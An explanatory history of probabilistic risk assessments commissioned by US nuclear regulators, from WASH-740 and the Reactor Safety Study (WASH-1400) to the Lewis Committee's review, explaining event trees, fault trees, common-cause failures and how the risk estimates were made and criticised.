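# Risk Studies Commissioned by US Nuclear Regulators, from WASH-1400 to SOARCA and the Vogtle Study

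## What the studies were and who carried them out

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant identifies what can go wrong, how likely each accident is, and what harm it would do. US regulators have commissioned a series of these assessments since the 1970s. The first full one was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. The latest covers a whole site, the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

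The analysts had to estimate the risk because they could not measure it. In 1975 about 50 large commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had yet had an accident that released significant radioactivity. The analysts instead worked from failures that were common enough to count, such as pump failures, valve failures and mistakes by maintenance workers.

### Safety before the numbers

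Until 1975 the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had also charged with promoting nuclear power. Its staff judged safety largely without numerical probabilities. A designer listed the "credible" accidents, known as design-basis accidents, and had to show that the plant could cope with each. Calling an accident credible involved a judgement about its probability, but nobody had put a number on it. Bartel (2016) explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that a loss of outside electrical power counted as credible, while a meteor strike was possible but not credible, so the designer could leave it out.

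Alongside the design-basis accidents, regulators relied on defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public so that if one fails, the next should hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a sealed metal cladding around the fuel, a sealed steel coolant system around the clad fuel, and a containment building around the coolant system.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, or WASH-740. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was preparing a law on compensation for accident victims and wanted to know how much the compensation could cost. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a reactor with a thermal output of 500 megawatts, small by later standards, 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to the anti-nuclear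 newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007). They assumed that the reactor lost its coolant and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. They estimated that the accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

After polling experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at roughly one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes the AEC's admission that nobody knew, or ever would know, the exact figure. Bartel adds that some of the experts had refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that one existed. Critics could therefore cite the death toll in WASH-740, while the AEC had no reliable estimate of its likelihood to offer in response.

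In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update to WASH-740, hoping that newer safety systems would reduce the estimated harm. But reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, and the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the new worst case at 45,000 deaths. The AEC then tried to soften this result by estimating how likely such an accident was, and Wellock describes two attempts. Planning Research Corporation, working from the short operating record, could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, came out between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the highest figure in that range is 200,000 times smaller than the limit derived from the operating record. The regulatory staff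 thought both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

Meanwhile, the qualitative case for reactor safety was weakening. In 1966, expert reviewers of two large proposed reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The barriers were therefore not independent, because the accident that destroyed the first could also destroy the last. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the nuclear community could no longer call the damage in WASH-740 impossible. It had to argue that such damage was very improbable, which required probabilities that outsiders would believe.

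Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC refused but promised him a new study. The AEC was also leaving the worst accidents out of environmental impact statements, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted it to justify this with more than expert judgement. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to plan the work. Hanauer had doubts, and wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

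The AEC's two jobs, promotion and regulation, conflicted, and Congress abolished it in 1974, before it could publish the final version of the study. The Energy Reorganization Act gave its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), "only one mission", to assure safety. The NRC came into being on 19 January 1975 and took over the study, whose draft had been out for comment since August 1974.

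### A definition of risk

The usual definition comes from two consultants, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who wrote it down six years after WASH-1400. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

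R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the simpler definition of risk that many people use, probability times consequence, because it loses information. An accident that kills one person and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year gives an average of 0.001 deaths a year. So does one that kills 1,000 people and has a 1 in a million chance, yet few people would call the two situations the same. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the list of scenarios and draw it as a curve. They ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst, so that each point on the curve gives the yearly chance of damage at least that large. WASH-1400 contains the best-known curves of this kind.

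They also distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is something one could in principle count, such as core melts per thousand reactor-years, while a probability, in their usage, measures a person's state of knowledge. An analyst can therefore be uncertain about a frequency and express that uncertainty as a probability distribution.

Kaplan and Garrick conceded that no list of possible accidents is ever complete, so the accident that matters may be one nobody thought of. They gave two replies. First, any alternative to building reactors has unlisted accidents too, so the gap does not by itself favour either choice. Second, analysts can add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its probability from the evidence, starting with the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. The second reply includes unlisted accidents in the calculation but does little to establish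 how likely they are. In 1975 the industry had about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. If unlisted accidents happened on average once every 1,000 reactor-years, there would still have been about an 80 percent chance of seeing none.

### One accident, from the pipe to the cancer

Analysts divide the calculation into three levels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Level 3 PRA Project* page explains that the results of each level are inputs to the next. The example below follows a single accident through the levels, using invented round numbers for the probabilities.

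Level 1 covers an accident up to the point of damage to the reactor core. Suppose a large pipe in the cooling system breaks, which happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. The water is at 50 to 100 times the pressure of a car tyre, so some of it flashes to steam and blows out of the hole. The loss of water stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat. At first this heat is a few percent of full power, enough to melt the fuel unless emergency pumps supply water soon.

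An event tree follows the accident forward from the break and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. To find the chance that the emergency cooling fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works back from that failure to its causes, such as a pump that will not start or a valve that a maintenance crew left shut. If that chance is 1 in 100, this accident damages the core once in a million reactor-years. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all such accidents.

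Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already gone wrong. If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 only if the failures are unrelated. A crew that services both pumps incorrectly can disable both at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

Level 2 follows the radioactivity from the melting fuel to the outside air. Water sprays and filters trap some of it, and some settles on surfaces inside the containment. The containment may hold for a time, or steam pressure may burst it early. The molten fuel may also eat through the concrete floor, in which case the soil traps most of the non-gaseous material. For each outcome, the analyst works out a source term, which is the amount, chemical form and timing of the release. If fuel melts once in a million reactor-years and the containment bursts early in one of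 every ten melts, the frequency of that release is 1 in 10 million reactor-years.

Level 3 starts with the source term and covers where the wind carries the material, how many people live there, how fast they leave, what dose they receive and how it affects their health. A very high dose can cause an early fatality, which WASH-1400 defined as a death within about a year. Lower doses can cause a latent cancer fatality decades later. If this release would give a person living nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually dying of a cancer it caused, that chance is the conditional risk. Multiplying it by the release's frequency of 1 in 10 million per year gives a risk of 1 in 10 billion per year.

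A real study repeats this many times over. The WASH-1400 team computed health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

### The two health objectives

Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had two quantitative health objectives for judging whether a risk such as 1 in 10 billion is small. Both compare a plant's risk to its neighbours with risks they already run. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to an average nearby individual's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Plant operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the nearby population's risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. *Evaluation Guidelines For Public Protection From Radiation*, part of a US Department of Energy standard, takes the nearby population to be everyone within 10 miles.

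To turn the percentages into numbers one needs the background rates, and WASH-1400 supplies a set from around 1970:

- An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 1 in 1,600 a year. One-thousandth of that is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 1.6 million a year.
- A population of 10 million could expect about 17,000 potentially fatal cancers a year. One-thousandth of that rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person, or about 1 in 600,000 a year.

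The limits vary slightly with the statistics used. For example, a background accident rate of 1 in 2,000 gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and rounding the cancer figure gives one of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk from the hypothetical pipe break is less than one ten-thousandth of the cancer limit, but that limit applies to the combined risk from thousands of possible accidents. Only a Level 3 PRA produces figures that analysts can compare directly with the objectives, because the first two levels don't estimate the doses people would receive. Both objectives are annual averages, as the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) pointed out, so a plant can meet them and still run a much higher risk for short periods, such as during certain shutdown operations. Neither objective counts contaminated land or the cost of relocating people.

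### Who paid and who did the work

| Study | Date | Who paid | Who did the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 | 1957 | AEC, at Congress's request | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Put an upper limit on accident damage for the compensation law |
| Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) | 1975 | AEC, then NRC | Rasmussen of MIT and agency staff, with laboratories and contractors | Estimate the public risk from US reactors realistically |
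| Zion and Indian Point studies | 1981–82 | The utilities that owned the plants | Consultants to the utilities | Assess two plants near Chicago and New York |
| Siting study | 1982 | NRC | Sandia National Laboratories | Estimate accident consequences at reactor sites across the country |
| NUREG-1150 | 1990 | NRC | Sandia led the principal analyses | Reassess severe-accident risk at five plants with newer data |
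| SOARCA (State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses) | 2012 | NRC | Sandia and NRC staff | Model selected severe accidents in more realistic detail |
| Vogtle study (Level 3 PRA project) | 2020s | NRC | NRC staff are the named authors | Cover a whole site, including spent fuel and shutdown periods |

People often call WASH-1400 the Rasmussen report, which overstates Rasmussen's role. He directed the study as a part-time consultant, while Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it from day to day. They worked with some 60 people, about ten of them AEC employees and most of the rest from laboratories and private firms. Boeing and Lawrence Livermore Laboratory worked on fault trees, Battelle's Columbus laboratory on the release of radioactivity, and Brookhaven, which had produced WASH-740, on health effects. The team put the cost at about $4 million, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short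 history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, gives $3 million.

The team said that the AEC supplied a general charter and money but no other direction. Wellock's history, which draws on a notebook that an AEC staff member kept at the time, gives reason to doubt that account. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". One commissioner, James Ramey, meddled in staff assignments and added the section that compares nuclear risk with everyday risks. He opposed any study of consequences until May 1973, when Rasmussen brought the commissioners a rough early estimate that looked reassuring. The AEC approved the full study expecting a favourable answer. None of this shows that anyone altered a calculation, and some of the finished estimates were less reassuring than the sponsors had expected.

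Later studies drew on a fairly small group of contributors. Sandia, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had analysed data and modelled consequences for WASH-1400. It then carried out the 1982 siting study for the NRC, as the Canadian campaign group CCNR notes, and led the main analyses for NUREG-1150. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated groups had done them. Unlike the others, the Zion and Indian Point studies were commissioned by the plants' owners, who had an obvious interest in the result.

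The NRC's own staff have done more of the work on the Vogtle study than on earlier ones. The project's stated aims include building the staff's expertise in PRA and finding out what a new Level 3 study costs.

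## How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a core melt

The Reactor Safety Study based its estimate on two plants, one for each type of reactor that US utilities were building. Surry Unit 1, in Virginia, is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. The study used these plants because they were the largest of each type about to start operating.

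The Reactor Safety Study then applied its results for Surry and Peach Bottom to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final report of October 1975, the team argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, because safety requirements had tightened since designers started work on the two plants in 1966. That may have been true on average, but studying two plants could not reveal a weakness that existed only in some of the other 98.

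### Initiating events and event trees

The team began by locating the radioactivity in a nuclear plant. The core of a typical 1,000-megawatt plant contains about 8 billion curies (a unit of radioactivity) half an hour after shutdown. The pool that stores used fuel contains, on average, less than a twentieth as much. If the pool's cooling fails, the water takes about two weeks to boil away. The team therefore concentrated on ways the core could melt.

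The Reactor Safety Study sorted the events that could start a melt into two groups. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, valve or vessel breaks and the cooling water escapes. A transient is any other disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. Each plant had about ten transients a year, counting a few planned shutdowns, and nearly all were harmless. To shorten the list, the team compared transients that would lead to the same result and dropped those much less likely than the others. The transients that mattered were the loss of outside power and the loss of the systems that carry heat away from the plant.

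The team first planned to use fault trees for everything. Fault trees worked well for estimating how often one system fails, but poorly for describing accidents in which several safety systems depend on each other. So the team adapted the decision trees that businesses used and called the result event trees.

The final report illustrates the method with a large pipe break. Four systems then matter, in this order: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the containment air, and the containment itself. Each either works or fails, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible paths. But if the power fails, none of the other three systems can work, so the eight paths that begin with a power failure reduce to one, leaving nine paths in total.

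The trees had no branch for partial success. The team counted emergency cooling as a complete failure if it delivered less water than the core needed, and assumed that a core that began to melt would melt completely. Both simplifications exaggerate the risk. The team tried to remove such exaggerations from the sequences that mattered most.

### Fault trees and one worked sequence

Each branch of an event tree needs a probability, and engineers had been trying to calculate such probabilities for two decades. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation, which ran plutonium reactors for the government, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and estimating the probability of each one. According to Bartel, the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic figures. Neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both the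 reactors and the statistics. In the 1960s nuclear engineers took up the fault tree, which designers of the Minuteman missile had used. NASA had also adopted fault trees, but at about the same time it was backing away from them because of the large uncertainties in the results.

A fault tree combines failures through two kinds of gate. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the failure above, so the analyst adds their probabilities. At an AND gate, all of the failures below must happen to cause the one above, so the analyst multiplies them.

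In the team's own illustration, the failure at the top of the tree is a loss of electric power to all the emergency systems. These need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either is enough, so the two meet at an OR gate. If each has a failure probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is:

0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

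Strictly, the analyst should subtract the one-in-a-million chance that both fail, but this makes no practical difference. One level down, alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. Both sources must fail for the current to be lost, so an AND gate joins the two failures. The team extended each tree this way until it reached failures common enough to have statistics.

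The power failure can now go back into the event tree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years. The frequency of a break followed by a total loss of power is then:

10⁻⁴ × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year

The calculated frequency of this total loss of power is once in 5 million reactor-years. Without power, the emergency pumps cannot run, so the core melts. The containment sprays also stop working, and rising pressure may burst the containment building. The Reactor Safety Study repeated this calculation for thousands of accident paths, but a handful produced most of the risk.

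The 0.002 must be the probability of losing power *given that the pipe has broken*, because the accident shuts the reactor down, and the sudden loss of a large generator can disturb the grid that the plant's pumps depend on. The team estimated the chance of losing all power at the moment of a pipe break separately from the chance of losing it later in the accident.

Two competent analysts can draw different fault trees for the same system, and each has to decide which branches are too unlikely to follow. The team acknowledged that it could not prove any complex tree complete. It calculated failure probabilities for 22 systems at the pressurised water plant and 18 at the boiling water plant, and reported that they closely matched experience wherever records existed. This match is useful evidence for the individual systems, but it provides little evidence about combinations of system failures,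 because hardly any had happened.

### Failure rates from thin data

Reactors had not operated long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so the team used records from coal and oil power stations, chemical works and other industries. It asked specialists to raise the rates for equipment that would have to work in hot steam or radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the study, argues that data from other industries were adequate because a risk estimate needs to be right only to within about a factor of ten. The team rounded some of its averages to the nearest half power of ten, giving rates such as 1, 3 or 10 in a million.

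The Reactor Safety Study distinguished failures on demand (a pump that does not start) from failures in operation (a pump that starts and then stops) and failures in standby, which stay hidden until somebody tests the equipment. Suppose a standby component fails once in a million hours and a crew tests it every 720 hours, about once a month. A failure between tests will go unnoticed for 360 hours on average, so the chance that the component is broken when an accident happens is 360 in a million, or about 1 in 2,800. Testing twice as often would halve this chance, unless the tests themselves introduced faults, such as a valve that the crew forgot to reopen.

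To estimate human error, the analysts started from general error rates and adjusted them for the operator's stress, the layout of the controls, training, written instructions, feedback from the displays, and whether a second person checked the work. They also looked for actions that the same person would perform, since someone who misreads an instruction at the first valve may well misread it at the second. In several systems, human error, testing and maintenance contributed more to the failure probability than equipment faults did.

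### Combining the uncertainties

For most of the failure rates, the top of the uncertainty range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The team described each range with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits an estimate that might be ten times too high or ten times too low, because the distribution makes a value more than ten times the median as likely as one less than a tenth of it.

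The team used Monte Carlo sampling to find what these ranges implied for a whole system. A computer picked a random value for each failure rate from its distribution, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this many times with new values. The spread of the answers showed the uncertainty in the result. The team reported that replacing the lognormal with another distribution made little difference, because the ranges were so wide.

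Suppose an accident requires two failures, and the estimate of each probability could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The product of the two could then be wrong by as much as a factor of 100. If the errors are unrelated, both estimates are unlikely to be far too low together, so the comparable range for the product is a factor of about 26 either way (10 to the power √2). The factor of 100 is right for two identical pumps, because both probabilities use the same estimated failure rate and any error in it affects both equally.

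A lognormal distribution also has a long upper tail, which pulls its average above its median. If 90 percent of the distribution lies within a factor of ten of the median, the average is about 2.7 times the median. Two analysts can therefore quote different figures from the same calculation if one uses the average and the other uses the median.

### Why dependence matters

The team called its search for common-mode failures, which are multiple failures with a shared cause, the most uncertain area of the study. It did much of this search within the trees. If one system's failure would disable others, the team gave those others a failure probability of one. The fault trees were detailed enough to show when two systems shared a pipe or a valve. These corrections could greatly raise the estimated frequency of an accident, because a single probability replaced the product of several.

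Some links between components were too obscure to model. For example, two pumps might share a manufacturing defect or a badly written maintenance procedure that nobody had noticed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an appendix on methods for such cases, including "bounding techniques", of which the square-root method is the best known.

In the example of the two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands, either pump can do the job alone. The lowest plausible probability that both fail comes from treating their failures as independent. The highest comes from treating them as completely dependent, so that whatever stops one pump stops the other. The square-root method takes the geometric mean of these two bounds, which is the square root of their product.

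| Assumption | Each pump fails once in 100 demands | Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Completely dependent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Square-root method | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |

The choice of assumption changes the answer by a factor of 100 for the less reliable pumps and by a factor of 1,000 for the more reliable ones. An error this large would be much larger than most errors in the failure rates.

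The geometric mean has some mathematical appeal because it is the median of any lognormal distribution that has the two bounds equally far out in its tails. But the method uses no information about how the pumps are connected. It implies that, once one pump has failed, the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too in the first column, but only about a 1 in 32 chance in the second. There is no physical reason why more reliable pumps should be less likely to share a defect or a careless maintenance crew. If anything, one would expect shared causes to account for more of the failures once designers have removed the random ones.

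### The estimated frequency of a core melt

The study added up the probabilities of the accident sequences and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The August 1974 draft had estimated 6 × 10⁻⁵. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) attributes the small change to the correction of minor errors. Some 90 organisations and individuals had sent about 1,800 pages of comments. One comment led the team to triple its estimate for certain accidents at boiling water reactors in which the operators cannot stop the chain reaction, but this barely changed the total.

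The estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt among 100 reactors. Some people then expected 1,000 reactors by 2000, which would raise the chance to 1 in 20, but the team rejected that calculation, arguing that later reactors would be safer.

The executive summary gives the uncertainty in the probabilities of nuclear accidents as a factor of five in either direction. For core melts, that means a range from one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 4,000. The industry's operating record was too short to test this estimate. Even if a melt happened on average once in 200 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none by 1975 would have been better than one in three.

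Small pipe breaks were prominent among the leading sequences. Designers had worried most about the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, but smaller breaks are more frequent. After a small break, the reactor can stay at high pressure for a long time, so it needs pumps that can inject water against that pressure. The operators also have more to do and more chances to make mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian credits the study with identifying small breaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

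Transients were important because they are common. If a plant has ten transients a year and its core is to melt less than once in 20,000 years, its shutdown and cooling systems must fail together in fewer than one transient in 200,000. Even a rare link between failures in those systems would push the rate above that limit.

The team called the third kind of accident an interfacing-systems loss-of-coolant accident. It involved the valves that separate the high-pressure coolant system from low-pressure piping, some of which runs outside the containment building. If a few of these valves fail, the reactor's full pressure reaches the weaker pipes and bursts them. The core can then lose its coolant, which escapes outside the containment along with any radioactivity it carries.

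The rupture of the reactor vessel itself, on the other hand, proved too unlikely to affect the total.

The Reactor Safety Study found that most core melts would do little harm, which was perhaps its most surprising result. Engineers had commonly assumed that a melt meant a public disaster, so they had worked on preventing melts rather than studying them. The team found that in the most likely case the fuel would take half a day to a day to melt through the containment floor into the soil, leaving time for much of the radioactivity to decay or settle. They expected a typical melt to cause less than one death and under $1 million of damage outside the plant. They estimated that about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people within a year, and one in 5,000 would kill 1,000 or more. The study's low estimate of the overall risk therefore depended as much on the containment, the wind and the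 soil as on the reliability of the pumps.

### Fires, earthquakes and sabotage

On 22 March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The flame ignited the foam seal around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and destroyed cables that served many safety systems, including the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators used pumps outside the emergency system to keep the fuel covered with water.

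This was a common-cause failure like the one in the pump example. The reactor had several separate cooling systems, but their cables ran close together. The draft had mentioned such fires but had not quantified their risk. For the final version, the team added a calculation, with a graph of how the chance of a melt changed during the fire, and concluded that large electrical fires made no significant difference to the total.

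As a rough check on that conclusion, one fire like Browns Ferry's in about 200 reactor-years suggests a frequency of about 0.005 per reactor-year, though a single event is a weak basis for any rate. At that rate, such fires would add no more than a tenth to the core-melt frequency only if fewer than one in 1,000 of them led to a melt. The outcome at Browns Ferry depended on operators improvising with whatever equipment still worked, and nobody had good data on how often that succeeds.

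Earthquakes pose a similar problem, because the shaking reaches every component at once. The team analysed them separately from failures inside the plant, along with tornadoes, floods, aircraft crashes and fragments flung from a broken turbine, and judged that they added little to the risk. This judgement rested partly on design rules that already required safety equipment to survive strong earthquakes. The team checked the designs of selected components and structures against these rules, and adjusted its failure rates where the designs did not meet them. Such checks can find weak components, but they do not show how many would fail together in an earthquake stronger than the designers had assumed.

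The team left sabotage out of the calculation altogether, because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability of an attack.

### Meteorites, dam failures and 100 reactors

Most readers learned about the study from three charts at the front of its executive summary. Two charts plotted deaths. One compared reactors with man-made accidents such as air crashes, fires, explosions and dam failures, and the other compared them with earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and meteorites. The third chart compared property damage. Each line was a cumulative curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick later described. Both axes of each chart rose in powers of ten, and the line for 100 reactors lay far below nearly all the others. The team concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to cause large numbers of deaths.

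An accompanying table included these figures:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
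| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The team based the line for dams on a list it compiled of failures in the United States from 1889 to 1972, and the lines for hurricanes and earthquakes on records from 1900 to 1972. It had to calculate the lines for meteorites and commercial reactors because nobody had seen either kill 1,000 people.

For reactors, the Reactor Safety Study multiplied the frequency of each release by the probabilities of the weather and of the number of people downwind. It used 90 samples of recorded weather, each with a probability of 1 in 90. It divided the area around each plant into 16 wedges and gave the most crowded ones a low probability, because the wind would rarely blow towards them. Each group of similar sites had about 17 reactors, and so about 272 wedges, which gave one particular crowded wedge a probability of 1 in 272. A release expected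 once in a million reactor-years would therefore coincide with that wedge and one particular weather sample about once in 24 billion reactor-years. The study's worst case, 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per plant per year. WASH-740 had estimated a similar toll, 3,400 deaths, for a much smaller reactor.

The notes under the charts give the uncertainty in reactor accident probabilities as a factor of five either way. For the largest disasters on record, they give a range from 20 times lower to five times higher than the plotted probability. The team thus claimed at least as much precision for reactor accidents that had never happened as for these recorded disasters. An outside committee that reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a few years later criticised the summary's "soothing tones".

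The charts also left out most of the people a reactor accident might kill. They counted only early fatalities because, according to a footnote, comparable data on delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster were not available. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team estimated 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, which would make about 5,000 in thirty years. With 100 reactors, such an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the charts show fewer than ten deaths at that frequency. Between the draft and the final report, the average number of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the team corrected an error about how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away. Since the charts excluded those cancers, the correction did not change their lines for deaths.

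## The Lewis Committee and other reviews of the Reactor Safety Study

Outside reviewers examined the Reactor Safety Study for four years, starting with the draft of August 1974. Commenters on the draft included the Environmental Protection Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission's own regulatory staff, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (a standing expert panel that advised on reactor licences) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power. In a reply published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the study team decided that most of the comments needed no response. It said that some readers had missed information elsewhere in the report and others had disagreed without offering evidence.

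The comments on the consequences of accidents had more effect, and the team wrote an almost entirely new appendix. In addition to the sevenfold rise in delayed cancers, the estimates rose sixfold for early illnesses, fivefold for the area of land that would need decontamination, and tenfold for the area that people would have to leave. The team maintained that none of this changed its basic conclusion that reactor risks were small compared with other risks.

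The American Physical Society had meanwhile set up its own study group on reactor safety under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In 1975 the group endorsed event trees and fault trees as a way to compare accidents, but it had no confidence in the absolute probabilities.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, held hearings on the final version of the study in June 1976, and his staff published a critical report the following January. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a group that included critics write a new summary, because he thought the existing one misled readers about how certain and comprehensive the study was. The NRC refused, saying that the summary recorded its authors' views and that a new one would not change them. It offered an independent review instead. Udall accepted, but insisted that the reviewers state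 how accurate the study was and what its limits were.

### The Lewis group

The NRC chose Lewis to lead the review, which he and six colleagues finished in September 1978 with the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group had to clarify the study's achievements and limitations, assess the comments on it, survey the state of risk assessment, and advise the NRC whether and how to use such assessments.

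Two members, Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, had served with Lewis on the physicists' study group. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had run the NRC's research office. Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, and William Rowe for the Environmental Protection Agency. The seventh member was Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

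The group was described as independent, but it had ties to the NRC. Saul Levine, who had run the Reactor Safety Study day to day, approached Lewis on the NRC's behalf, and the two redrafted the charter and proposed the members. A month before the group reported, Budnitz became deputy director of the NRC's research office. Lewis told the NRC's chairman that no commissioner had tried to influence the result, and the severity of the report supports his statement.

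The group called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and its method sound. It reasoned that event trees and fault trees only apply logic, so the problems had to come from how the team had used them. The study had also made some reactors safer. The team had found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to core melts at the pressurised water plant, and the plants with this problem had since dealt with it.

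### Objections to the probabilities

Lewis and his colleagues criticised most sharply the square-root method for common-cause failures, which takes the geometric mean of a low and a high estimate. They illustrated it with the control rods that stop the chain reaction in a boiling water reactor. The team had put the chance that a single rod fails at about 1 in 10,000 and wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods fail together:

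- If the failures are independent, the chance is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If one in every hundred single failures also disables the other two rods, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.
- The geometric mean of these two figures is 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues called the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. They wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An ordinary average gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the logarithmic midpoint.

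They preferred a newer NRC staff estimate for the whole shutdown system, based on an actual failure. A test at the Kahl reactor in Germany had shown that relays could not trigger a shutdown because their plastic coating had not cured properly. The staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks, so the chance that the system would fail when needed was about 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the rod calculation. One failure is weak evidence, but tests had found the same defect at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it started operating.

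The treatment of common causes had another weakness besides the method. The team had looked for them mainly in accident sequences it had already judged likely enough to matter. An earthquake or a fire could make a discarded sequence much more likely, and the team would have missed it.

For earthquakes, the team had assumed that at least two safety systems must fail to cause a melt, but forgot to multiply by the number of possible pairs, which is 45 if there are ten systems. The team then also used the square-root method. Two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, T. Hsieh and David Okrent, had allowed for mistakes in design and construction and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The Lewis group thought nobody had yet done the work needed to settle the question.

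The group also criticized the team's estimate that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of causing a melt. During the fire, the last four working relief valves, which kept the reactor's pressure low, failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank of compressed air that operated them ran out. The team treated this as a random failure with an average delay of five and a half hours, which implies a 63 percent chance that the valves would fail sooner. The group remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

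Lewis and his colleagues declined to propose a better figure. But at one such fire in about 200 reactor-years, even the team's own figure would add about a third to the core-melt frequency, which is too much to call insignificant, as the team had.

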